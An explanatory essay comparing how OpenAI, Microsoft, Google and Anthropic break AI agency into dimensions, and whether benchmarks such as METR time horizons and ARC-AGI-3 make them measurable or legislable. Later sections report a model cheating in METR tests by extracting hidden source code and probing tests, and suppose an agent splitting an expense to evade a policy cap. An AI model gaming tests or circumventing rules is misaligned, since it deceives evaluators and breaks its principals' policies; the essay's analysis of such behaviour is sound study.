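# How AI developers break agency into dimensions, and whether any can be measured or legislated

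## What the four documents are and what each one lists

An AI agent plans and takes actions through tools to reach a goal, whereas a chatbot only answers. Four companies that build agents have each published a document on how to govern or secure them: OpenAI in December 2023, Microsoft in April 2025, Google in May 2025 and Anthropic in August 2025. Each document breaks agency, or the control of it, into a short list of parts. OpenAI lists ways in which systems can be more or less agentic, Microsoft lists abilities that agents have, and Google and Anthropic list what developers should do. Whether anyone could measure these parts or write them into law depends largely on the kind of list they come from.

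Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines an agent as a system that directs its own processes and use of tools. It plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts in a loop until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. In an example much like one in a post Anthropic published after its framework, an employee returns from a business trip and tells an agent to submit photographed receipts as expense claims. The agent transcribes each photograph, picks out the vendor and amount, assigns a category and enters the claim in the employer's expense system. If the system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may stop and ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from a shared drive before trying again. A fixed script doesn't direct itself in this way, so it could manage the early steps but could handle the rejected bill only if its programmer had foreseen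 the problem.

Anthropic divides an agent into four components. The model is the trained system that reads the receipts and works out the next step. The harness is the software and instructions that turn the model into an agent and set its limits. In the expense example, the harness might instruct the model to flag any amount over a hundred dollars, or never to submit a claim until the employee confirms it. Tools are the services and programs the agent can call, such as email, a calendar or the expense system. Without them, the model can read a receipt but cannot file it. The environment is the product in which the agent runs and the files, websites and systems it can reach, so the same agent has different data and stakes on a company laptop than on a private phone. Anthropic observes that most policy debate centres on the model. However, an agent's behaviour depends on all four components,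 so testing the model alone does not fully test the agent.

Several other terms recur throughout this literature. A permission lets an agent use a given tool, account or data source. Human approval is a person's explicit consent before the agent carries out an action or a plan. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the agent will read, such as tiny print on an invoice, and the agent may follow them as if its user had given them. Autonomy means acting without human direction, and people use the word in three distinct senses. The expense-filing agent may be able to file a claim alone (a capacity), the employer may allow it to do so (a permission), and it may routinely do so (a practice).

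### A property that comes in degrees

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, the oldest of the four documents, is a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, published by OpenAI. It is about who is responsible for an accident. In one example, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead. The company that trained the model could have made it more reliable, the company that runs the assistant could have required approval, the user could have refused to let it spend money, and even the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Any of them could have prevented the loss, so they can all blame one another.

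Shavit and colleagues therefore want society to agree on baseline practices for three parties: the model developer, which trains the model; the system deployer, which builds and operates the product around it; and the user, who starts the agent and gives it a goal. For the expense-filing agent, these might be an AI company, a seller of accounting software and the employee with the receipts. Shavit and colleagues hope the practices will inform regulation, contracts, insurance and the standards that courts apply. They also say each practice raises open questions that need answers before anyone codifies it.

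The practices matter more as systems become more agentic, and so the white paper needs a word for the degree. Shavit and colleagues define "agenticness" as how far a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". The definition has four components:

- Goal complexity: how hard the system's goal would be for a human, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A system that correctly answers questions about programming and law has more of it than a classifier that only sorts the same questions into "programming" and "law".
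- Environmental complexity: how complex the settings are in which the system can succeed, for instance whether they span several domains, involve several parties, demand work over a long period or call for several outside tools. A system that plays every board game expertly ranks above one that plays only chess.
- Adaptability: how well the system copes with new or unexpected circumstances. Human customer-service staff have more of it than automated systems that follow rules.
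- Independent execution: how far the system can reliably achieve its goals with limited human intervention or supervision. A car with level 3 autonomous driving, which needs no human intervention under certain circumstances, has more of it than an ordinary car.

All these examples rank one system above another. Only the car example uses an existing scale. Its "level 3" is one of the numbered levels of driving automation, and a level 2 car would fall between the two systems it compares. The white paper gives no such levels for AI agents and no number or unit for the other three components, so it ranks agents only in clear cases. In *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, a talk for OpenAI's forum, Shavit (2024) said that he and his co-authors had concluded that there is "no binary notion" of whether a system is an agent. He described a continuum along which a system moves as any phrase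 of the definition gets "ratcheted up".

Shavit and colleagues also distinguish agenticness from consciousness, a humanlike manner, a physical body, and performance on a given task. The last distinction makes agenticness harder to measure, because most tests of AI systems score performance on given tasks. Shavit and colleagues do allow that better performance may "unlock" a system's ability to act as an agent in some contexts.

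The idea that agency comes in degrees is older than OpenAI's paper. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, declined to define agency as something that a system either has or lacks. The authors, most of them at the University of Cambridge, wrote for a June 2023 conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and their purpose was to anticipate harms before developers deployed more agentic systems widely. They name four characteristics that tend to raise a system's agency, especially in combination:

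- Underspecification: how far the system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how to go about it.
- Directness of impact: how far the system's actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness: how far the system acts as if its makers had designed or trained it for one quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far the system makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

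Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, follows the links, reads the papers and writes the text. A more agentic system takes only the topic and searches the literature by itself. The user no longer needs to specify which papers are relevant, but also loses the ability to do so.

OpenAI's list is related to this one, but the differences affect measurement. Long-term planning is only one consideration under environmental complexity. Shavit and colleagues treat goal-directedness as an assumption, supposing that one can model an agentic system as having goals. They include underspecification in their general description of agentic systems but not among the four components, and they add adaptability. The closest match is between directness of impact and OpenAI's independent execution, but the latter includes reliability. For example, an agent that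 files incorrect expense claims without supervision has a very direct impact but poor independent execution.

Shavit and colleagues credit "recent literature" for treating agenticness as a property rather than a category. They probably meant Chan and colleagues' paper. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) cites the two works together for the idea of systems with "relatively high degrees of agency".

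Chan and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency. They point out that many factory robots are highly autonomous but lack agency, because they work strictly within the factory and affect only the product they are making. Some critics call AI agency a myth that hides the people who design these systems and the often exploitative labour behind them. Chan and colleagues share this worry but still defend describing systems as agentic. They argue that developers do not fully control what machine-learning systems do, and that people who rule out machine agency in advance will fail to recognise when they are giving up their own. As they use the term, calling a system agentic does not shift any moral responsibility from humans to the system.

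### An inventory of abilities

*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, lists 27 ways in which an agentic system can fail. Ten occur only in agents, such as one agent impersonating another. The other seventeen, including hallucination, also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, released the taxonomy on 24 April 2025. It draws on the team's tests of Microsoft's own agents, reviews by other groups in the company and interviews with outside practitioners. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven categories. Microsoft recommends the taxonomy to engineers who design agents, security and safety staff who test them before launch, and people who manage risk in large organisations.

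To settle what counts as an agentic system, Bryan and colleagues borrowed a definition from the World Economic Forum: "autonomous systems that sense and act upon their environment to achieve goals". It turned out to cover a great deal, from a single agent that follows set steps at a user's request to groups of agents that respond to events with wide latitude. They therefore broke the definition down into five abilities:

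- Autonomy: making decisions and performing actions independently to achieve an objective.
- Environment observation: taking in information about the surroundings in which the system operates.
- Environment interaction: acting to change the state of those surroundings.
- Memory: keeping information about the user, the task, the environment or other context, over short and long terms.
- Collaboration: working with other agents to achieve an objective.

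They write that most agentic systems will have some or all of these abilities. The expense-filing agent observes its environment when it reads the receipts and interacts with it when it enters a claim. It has memory if it retains the hotel cap for the next trip, and it collaborates only if it passes part of the work to another agent. The list is useful to testers because each ability is a likely source of failures. An agent with no memory, for example, is not vulnerable to memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants instructions or false information that the agent later recalls and acts on.

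Bryan and colleagues also describe six patterns that they saw in existing or planned systems. A user-driven system starts work when somebody requests a specific task, whereas an event-driven one monitors events and acts on them independently of the user. In a declarative system the user sets the path of actions. An evaluative system has a goal instead of a task, and assesses the problem with "higher autonomy". A user-collaborative system works alongside a person and may ask that person for steps. The last pattern, the multi-agent system, has three forms:

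- Hierarchical: often one planning agent gives tasks to lower-level agents.
- Collaborative: agents, often of equal rank, try to reach consensus on the objectives and on how to achieve them.
- Distributive: agents from separate systems work together, as in a swarm of drones.

One system can fit several patterns. Bryan and colleagues give the example of a set of agents that investigates security incidents, which fits the event-driven, evaluative and collaborative multi-agent patterns. Their phrase "higher autonomy" implies that autonomy varies between systems, but they give no scale for it.

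### Duties on the builder

Google and Anthropic list principles for the people who make agents. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents*, address "agentic product developers" and worry about two risks above all. One is the rogue action, meaning behaviour that is unintended, harmful or against policy, and the other is the disclosure of sensitive data. They propose three principles:

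- Agents must have well-defined human controllers. Every agent needs a definite set of people who control it, and the system must reliably distinguish their instructions from all other input. It should also require explicit confirmation before critical or irreversible actions, such as a significant financial transaction.
- Agent powers must have limitations. An agent's powers are the actions it can take and the resources it can reach, and these should fit its purpose and its controller's tolerance for risk. Users must be able to inspect and revoke what they have delegated, and the agent must not be able to widen its own permissions.
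- Agent actions and planning must be observable. Developers should log inputs, tool calls, outputs and, ideally, intermediate reasoning, and should label each available action by its properties, for instance whether it only reads data or also changes something.

The principle of limited powers extends an older security rule, least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions its task needs. Díaz and colleagues also want permissions to change with the user's current request. They would enforce these limits partly with policy engines, software outside the model that applies fixed rules to each proposed action and allows it, blocks it or refers it for approval.

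This paper appears to come from Google itself, though people sometimes credit it to Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory. The paper carries Google's name and doesn't mention DeepMind. The research-site entry for Díaz and Olive (2025) reads "Google (2025)", and Chuvakin (2025), in *How Google secures AI Agents*, presented the paper as a Google report on behalf of Google Cloud's security office. DeepMind's security researchers issued a separate white paper in May 2025 on defending the Gemini models against prompt injection. The post announcing it, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), includes the phrase "our agentic security principles and guidelines". The phrase may refer to the same three principles, but it doesn't show that anyone at DeepMind helped write them.

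One of Google's requirements may be impossible to meet at present. The controller principle requires a system to distinguish its user's instructions from everything else it reads, but Díaz and colleagues concede that current language models do not rigorously separate the two. Willison (2025), in *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*, objected that some of their questions for developers imply "a solution that does not exist". This matters less for a paper that Google calls an "aspirational framework" than it would for a statute, because even a clearly worded legal duty is of little use if no developer can fulfil it.

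Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* names no individual authors. It covers more ground than Google's paper, in softer words: where Díaz and colleagues write "must", Anthropic writes "we aim to adhere". The company calls the framework an early one and hopes that it will help to establish standards and guide other developers. It has five principles:

- Keeping humans in control while enabling agent autonomy. People should retain control over how an agent pursues their goals, particularly before high-stakes decisions. If an agent for managing expenses finds that a company overspends on software subscriptions, the company would probably want a person to approve any cancellation.
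- Transparency in agent behavior. People need to see how an agent goes about a problem, with enough detail to judge whether it is on track and not so much that they drown in it.
- Aligning agents with human values and expectations. An agent should do what its user actually wanted. One that receives the instruction to organise some files might delete apparent duplicates and restructure the user's whole system.
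- Protecting privacy across extended interactions. An agent that retains information should not carry sensitive matters from one context into another, for example from one department to the next.
- Securing agents' interactions. Agent systems should safeguard data and prevent misuse, including prompt injection, when they deal with other systems or agents.

Anthropic admits that reliable measures of alignment are hard to build, because innocent and malign causes of misbehaviour are difficult to evaluate at the same time. Until such measures exist, the company puts more weight on transparency and human control.

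### The lists side by side

The four lists contain seventeen items in total. The table groups them by subject, which none of the companies does. A dash means a list has no item on the subject, although the document may discuss it elsewhere. For example, Díaz and colleagues write about memory at some length but do not give it its own principle.

| Subject | OpenAI (components of agenticness) | Microsoft (abilities) | Google (principles) | Anthropic (principles) |
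|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without a person's direction | Independent execution | Autonomy | Well-defined human controllers | Keeping humans in control |
| Difficulty and range of goals | Goal complexity | – | – | – |
| Surroundings in which the agent works | Environmental complexity | Environment observation | – | – |
| Response to the unexpected | Adaptability | – | – | – |
| Power to change things | – | Environment interaction | Limited powers | – |
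| Retained information | – | Memory | – | Protecting privacy |
| Dealings with other agents and systems | – | Collaboration | – | Securing interactions |
| Visibility to people | – | – | Observable actions and planning | Transparency |
| Fit with what people want | – | – | – | Aligning with values and expectations |

Only the top row has an entry for all four documents, and those entries are different kinds of thing. Independent execution is a property that a system can have more or less of. Microsoft lists autonomy as an ability that a system either has or lacks. The entries for Google and Anthropic are duties of the developer.

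An assessor using OpenAI's component would ask how many claims the expense-filing agent gets right without help. One using Microsoft's inventory would ask whether the agent makes decisions for itself at all, and would then look for the failures that autonomy brings. One using Google's principle would ask about the developer's work, such as whether the agent has an identifiable controller and whether it stops for confirmation before an irreversible payment. How well the agent files claims doesn't determine how good its confirmation step is, or whether it has one. A neglected duty counts against the developer, but a high score on OpenAI's component doesn't count against the system in the same way, because Shavit and colleagues regard agenticness as a source of benefit as well as risk.

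The contrast between the lists is less sharp when the documents are compared as wholes. Besides their four components, Shavit and colleagues propose seven practices, including human approval, legible agent activity and a means of interrupting the agent, which are duties much like Google's. Bryan and colleagues also recommend controls, such as a unique identifier for each agent and an audit trail. Conversely, Díaz and colleagues make a point about degree when they write that greater autonomy and power bring both more usefulness and more risk. Still, only Shavit and colleagues grade the items on their list, so "dimension" describes their four components exactly but the other thirteen items only loosely.

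### When a dimension is measurable, and when it can carry a legal duty

None of the four companies offers a general test for whether the items on its list can be measured or legislated, so the tests used below are not taken from their documents. To count as measurable, a dimension needs something observable, a scale, and a procedure that gives two assessors the same result. To carry a legal duty, it also needs a threshold or a yes/no condition that the regulated party can know in advance and a regulator can check.

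An assessor has to judge each dimension by something observable. Adaptability can't be observed directly, but an assessor can see whether the expense-filing agent resolves a claim that the system has rejected. The scale may have many values, like a percentage, or only two, as when an agent either keeps a log or does not.

Repeatability is the hardest part. Suppose two assessors measure how much supervision the agent needs by counting how often an employee steps in. Only one of them counts the agent's question about the hotel cap as an intervention, and they test different claims, one using taxi receipts and the other hotel bills in three currencies. They will report different figures for the same agent, though neither has made a mistake. A usable procedure would have to fix what counts as an intervention, which claims go into the test, and which model, harness, tools and environment are being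 tested. The harness has to be fixed because a stricter instruction in it changes the count even when the model stays the same. Assessors rarely have such agreement even on narrower questions. Anthropic notes that there is no rigorous, standardised way to compare agents on their resistance to prompt injection or on how reliably they signal uncertainty. Each company tests its own systems by its own methods, and nobody verifies the results independently.

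The legal conditions rule out more candidates. A rule for "highly agentic" systems fails because nobody has defined the threshold, so a developer cannot tell whether its product is covered. A figure available only after months of use also fails, even if everyone agrees on how to compute it, because the developer has to decide on the release without it. A rule that the agent must obtain human approval for every payment above $1,000 meets both conditions, because the developer can build for it beforehand and a regulator can compare the payments with the approvals in the log. Whether $1,000 is a sensible figure is a separate question. If the rule also required the approving employee to have read the claim carefully, the developer would still understand the requirement, but the regulator could not verify it from the log, which would show only that the employee clicked to approve.

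## Goal complexity, environmental complexity and adaptability

Three of OpenAI's four components of agenticness concern how well a system copes with hard goals, complicated surroundings and unexpected events. OpenAI's white paper has no scale for any of them, but other researchers have built tests that come close to measuring them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete and has tried to score how messy a task is. The ARC Prize Foundation measures how efficiently an agent works out an unfamiliar game. Nobody designed these tests around OpenAI's definitions, and each covers only part of the component it comes closest to.

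### Hard goals and many goals

Shavit and colleagues define goal complexity by both how difficult a system's goals would be for a human and how wide a range of goals it can achieve, so a system can rate high on one and low on the other. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, had a single goal that almost no human could achieve. An office assistant that files expenses, books meeting rooms and orders lunch has many goals, all of them easy. Shavit and colleagues mention Deep Blue as an earlier agentic system, but their definition gives no way to rank it against the assistant. Their own example doesn't resolve this, because its two systems receive the same questions and differ mainly in whether they answer them or only sort them. Including range is also hard to reconcile with another passage in the white paper, which treats agenticness as distinct from the generality of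 a system's capabilities.

The definition also allows a goal to include target levels of reliability, speed and safety, so "file these receipts" and "file these receipts with no more than one error in a thousand" are different goals, and the second is more complex. Anyone measuring goal complexity therefore has to specify how reliably the system must succeed.

Bryan and colleagues' distinction between declarative and evaluative systems depends on who chooses the steps, although it can look like a simple version of goal complexity. A system that completes a complicated tax return by following two hundred prescribed steps is declarative, though many people would find the return hard. An agent that has to find a decent place for lunch is evaluative, even though its task is easy. The distinction is closer to what Chan and colleagues call underspecification, and it doesn't rank the systems within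 each group.

In Google's paper, Díaz and colleagues ask developers whether there are constraints on the complexity or length of an agent's plan. They ask because every cycle of the agent's planning loop is another chance for faulty logic, drift from the user's intention or hijacking by malicious data. If each cycle had a 1% chance of going wrong, independently of the others, a plan of 10 cycles would run without error about 90% of the time, and a plan of 100 cycles about 37% of the time.

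A developer can easily limit the length of a plan, for example to thirty tool calls per request, and a regulator could check the limit in a log. But an easy goal can require a long plan. Processing three hundred taxi receipts takes many steps and little skill, while finding the one fraudulent entry in a set of accounts may take far more skill in only a few steps. Limiting a plan's complexity would be harder, because Díaz and colleagues give no unit for it.

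### Time horizons

METR's time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, is the nearest thing to a measure of goal complexity. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another, with the rules shown only through examples, takes about an hour. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics processor takes eight hours.

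Kwa and colleagues measured how long tasks take by paying skilled people to do them and timing the attempts. They used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and took the geometric mean time of the successful attempts at each task as its length. For 21 tasks they relied on researchers' estimates instead. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

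Agents usually succeed less often as tasks get longer. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to its success rate against the logarithm of task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The formula can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the ratio is 1 and p is one half, regardless of the slope.

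METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a public tracker, gained an entry for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. On the original suite of tasks, the model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. These two figures are enough to recover the whole curve:

1. At 27 minutes p is 0.8, so (27/289)^β must equal 0.25.
2. Taking logarithms, β = ln 0.25 / ln (27/289), which is about 0.58.
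3. A 16-hour task lasts 960 minutes, and (960/289)^0.58 is about 2.
4. The predicted chance of success on that task is therefore 1/(1 + 2), or about 33%.

With this slope, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. Success therefore declines gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp boundary at the horizon between tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't. Claude Opus 4.5 was predicted to fail at one in five half-hour tasks and to succeed at one in three tasks more than three times as long as its horizon. The horizon also depends heavily on the chosen success rate, which supports the point that a reliability target is part of the goal. The same model looks capable of more than half a day's work at one target and less than half an hour's at the other.

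The accuracy of the 33% figure depends on the accuracy of the slope. Among the models in the original paper, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, whereas for Claude Opus 4.5 it was almost eleven times shorter. Had the ratio been five, the same calculation would have given about 26%. METR also published the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 before it found that an unnecessary penalty term had made every curve slightly too shallow, as it explained in a note on its modelling assumptions (METR, 2026). Its correction in March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

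A model with a predicted success rate of 50% at a given task length may still succeed consistently on some tasks of that length and fail consistently on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Factors other than length clearly affect how hard a task is for it. The horizon also measures task difficulty, not how long a deployed agent runs unattended, which belongs under independent execution.

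#### Which human, and which goals

OpenAI's definition doesn't specify which human should find the goal hard. Kwa and colleagues gave several real problems from one of METR's own software projects to the project's maintainers and to outside contractors. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The contractors were skilled programmers, but overall they took 5 to 18 times as long because they didn't know the project. The AI agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times and much worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. An assessor who used the maintainers' times would calculate much shorter horizons for the same agents.

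Human completion times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Many people failed their tasks. Kwa and colleagues calculated a horizon for their human participants in the same way as for the agents, and it was only about 1.5 hours, although participants could be paid for up to eight hours on a task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low because their payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up and move on to an easier task.

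Time horizons are a much weaker measure of the range of goals. The tasks are mainly technical, and none in the original suite requires a mouse. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, often with less robust data. Horizons in those areas also grew exponentially, but from different levels. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. An agent therefore has many horizons, and an assessor who wanted a single figure for goal complexity would have to decide how to weight each domain. A larger quantity of work does not lengthen the horizon either. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could do them in parallel.

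#### At the top of the scale

The method works best for agents that fail many of the long tasks, and the newest agents fail fewer and fewer of them. In its January update, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated. On 8 May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the tracker and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. As of 2 September, that was the latest entry in the tracker's log.

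METR did publish one further set of figures in June, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but outside the tracker. The model often cheated. On one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer, and on another it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would face. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
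|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The middle interval is so wide because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It also suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats. One organisation got answers that differ by a factor of more than twenty from one model and one set of runs. This measure therefore isn't repeatable for the most capable agents, which a regulator would care about most.

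The curve can also give odd results at long horizons. METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and replaced all its failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes. The altered results were strictly better, yet the horizon fell to 9 hours. The few failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, so it fell to 50% at a longer task length. If a law placed special duties on agents with a horizon above ten hours, a developer could escape them by making its agent more reliable at easy tasks. In the same test, the 80% horizon rose, as it should, almost doubling to over two hours.

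### Complex environments and messy tasks

Environmental complexity has more parts than goal complexity, and Shavit and colleagues don't say how much weight to give domains, parties, duration and tools. An agent that files expenses might use four tools for a few minutes in a single domain. An agent that negotiates an office lease might use only email but deal with a landlord, two lawyers and a finance department over several weeks. The lease negotiation seems more complex, but that is an intuition and doesn't follow from the definition. The definition also gives no way to rank closer cases, such as twelve tools and one party against three tools and four parties.

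In the white paper's board-game example, the system that plays every game ranks higher because it can succeed in a greater range of environments, not because any of the games is more complicated than chess. Range therefore counts towards both goal complexity and environmental complexity. Duration has a similar problem, since an eight-hour programming task could count as a hard goal, a long-running environment or both. Scoring the two components separately and adding the results would count some of the same facts twice.

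Bryan and colleagues at Microsoft do not grade environments by complexity. They count a meeting, a computer and a physical space as environments. An assessor can fairly easily tell whether a system observes or changes its environment, but this test puts an agent that reads one calendar in the same class as one that monitors a company's whole network.

METR's "messiness" factors are a more ambitious attempt to describe what makes one setting harder than another. Kwa and colleagues knew that their tasks were tidier than real work. A program scores every task, no task involves other autonomous agents, few punish a single mistake, and the surroundings usually stay still until the agent does something. They wanted to know whether this tidiness flattered the agents, so they wrote a list of 16 properties that they expected to make real work harder and rated the tasks of a minute or longer on each.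 The score is the number of properties that a task has. They fall roughly into five groups:

- Unstable surroundings: the environment changes by itself, the agent must coordinate in real time, an opponent exploits its weaknesses, or it is hard to tell which results the agent caused.
- Costly errors: a necessary resource can run out, the agent cannot easily return to the starting state, or it could easily make an irreversible mistake.
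- Unclear success: the scoring is not fully automatic, the instructions leave out some of the criteria, the task has unstated requirements, or the agent has no ready way to check its answer.
- Unusual demands: the agent must seek out information, deal with a novel situation, modify itself or improve itself.
- Origin: the task comes from real life and nobody has simplified it.

Filing receipts from one trip would score low, since the expense system immediately rejects bad claims and the agent can correct them. The score would rise if colleagues were editing the same claims at the same time, or if the agent had only one attempt at each claim.

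The tasks Kwa and colleagues rated had an average messiness score of 3.2, and none scored above 8. They estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of the same length, each additional point was associated with a success rate roughly 8.1% lower. This supports the idea that a task's environment adds difficulty not reflected in how long the task takes humans, although messiness explained only about a quarter of the variation in success that remained after accounting for length. Agents improved at about the same pace on messy and tidy tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates in both groups rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025.

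As a scale of environmental complexity, however, the list is both too broad and too narrow. It includes novelty, which OpenAI assigns to adaptability, and several points about scoring that matter mostly to people who build tests, but it omits the number of domains or tools. Because each property gets one point, an active opponent counts as much as a missing answer checker. Some ratings also take so much guesswork that two careful raters could easily disagree. To decide whether an irreversible mistake is likely, for example, a rater has to imagine a person at the 20th percentile of those with a background in the field and judge whether that person would have a better than 20% chance of permanently lowering the achievable score in the first half of the attempt.

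Kwa and colleagues also warn that their list may fit later models less well, because they picked properties they thought would trouble the models of the time. A small experiment shows that such expectations can be wrong. They took a task of finding a fact in a collection of documents, gave the files meaningless names and stopped telling the agent which report to look in. The time humans needed rose from 24 minutes to 53, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 also rose, from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 tended to search for the exact phrase "AR report", miss the document because its name was "ARA report", and guess. With less information, it searched more widely and found the answer more often. The changes made the environment more complex for humans but easier for o1. OpenAI's definition of environmental complexity doesn't specify whose difficulty counts, although its definition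 of goal complexity does refer to a human.

### Adaptability and what counts as new

OpenAI's "adaptability" concerns how a system copes with the unexpected, whereas the EU AI Act's "adaptiveness" concerns learning after deployment. In the white paper's customer-service example, it is easy to see which requests the automated system's rules don't cover. With a language model, it is much harder to tell what counts as unexpected. When an expense system rejects a hotel bill, the programmer who built the agent may not have anticipated it, but the model's training data probably included thousands of discussions of expense policies. If the model handles the rejection well, it may be adapting, or it may be repeating something it learned in training.

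To tell these apart, an assessor needs to know what the model was trained on, and usually only the developer knows that. METR keeps most of its tasks private for this reason, but the prompts and solutions for a minority are public. When METR excluded the public tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. METR thinks the horizon fell because the model is particularly strong at optimisation problems, which several of the public tasks involve. That explanation is plausible, but it depends partly on trusting Anthropic's statement, and an official test of adaptability would face the same problem.

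METR's definition of a novel situation avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the model's history. A task qualifies if an unusual constraint or property is a significant source of its difficulty, and the task would be much easier or more routine without it. Raters can look for such a feature in the task itself, and the task still counts as novel after every developer has trained on it.

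#### The same behaviour as a hazard

Google's paper has no principle for adaptability, but it discusses something close to it as a risk. Díaz and colleagues warn that the models inside agents are unpredictable, because the same input may not produce the same behaviour twice, and that complex behaviours can emerge that nobody explicitly programmed. Shavit and colleagues describe agentic systems as able to pursue goals over time without anyone having specified their behaviour in advance. Both descriptions fit an agent that responds to an unforeseen situation in a way its programmers didn't write.

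Suppose the expense system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, and the agent splits the bill into two claims that each fall below it. The agent has responded competently to an unexpected obstacle, and a test that measured only whether the claim went through would count this as adaptability. But splitting the bill breaks the employer's policy, so it is also what Google calls a rogue action. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol showed initiative in METR's tests by finding the hidden source code, although METR's rules forbade it. A score for adaptability therefore needs a rule about which solutions are legitimate, and the choice of rule can change the score a great deal.

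A fully repeatable system could still handle new situations well, and random variation in a system's answers to the same question doesn't make it adaptable. Developers can therefore reduce Google's first worry, about repeatability, without making a system less adaptable. They can't eliminate its second worry, about behavior programmers didn't foresee, in the same way, because a system that only did what its programmers had foreseen would be a fixed script.

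### ARC-AGI-3

The most direct test of adaptability so far is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The foundation's earlier tests set static puzzles, but it announced in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the previous year's competition, that the new one would require exploration, planning, memory and the ability to work out a goal. The agent plays simple visual games on a 64-by-64 grid without being told the controls, the rules or the aim, so it has to learn them by trying actions. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones in harder ways. According to *Schema* (2026), a paper on an agent for playing these games, there are 25 public games, 55 semi-private games that the organisers use for their own evaluations and 55 private games for competitions. Keeping most of the games back helps keep the test novel, since developers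 can practise on the public games but shouldn't have seen the others.

Finishing a level is not enough for a high score. In the benchmark's own paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation describes a measure called relative human action efficiency. It compares the number of actions an agent takes on each completed level with a baseline from human players who were new to the game, and then squares the ratio:

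level score = (human actions / agent actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

If the human baseline is 20 actions, an agent that also takes 20 scores 100%, one that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 80 scores about 6%. Exploratory actions count as much as actions that carry out a plan, so an agent that tries everything until something works will score badly even if it finishes the game. Later levels carry more weight within a game, and the overall result is the average across games. This is a proper scale with a fixed procedure, and it is much less ambiguous than the messiness score.

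Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very quickly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the semi-private games, depending on the harness.

#### Two scores for one model

To play a game, a model needs a harness to pass it each new screen, send its chosen action back to the game and control what it can carry from one step to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses that differ mainly in what they let the model carry forward. In the Standard harness, which works with any company's models, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. Astra scored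 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapter, at about $19,000.

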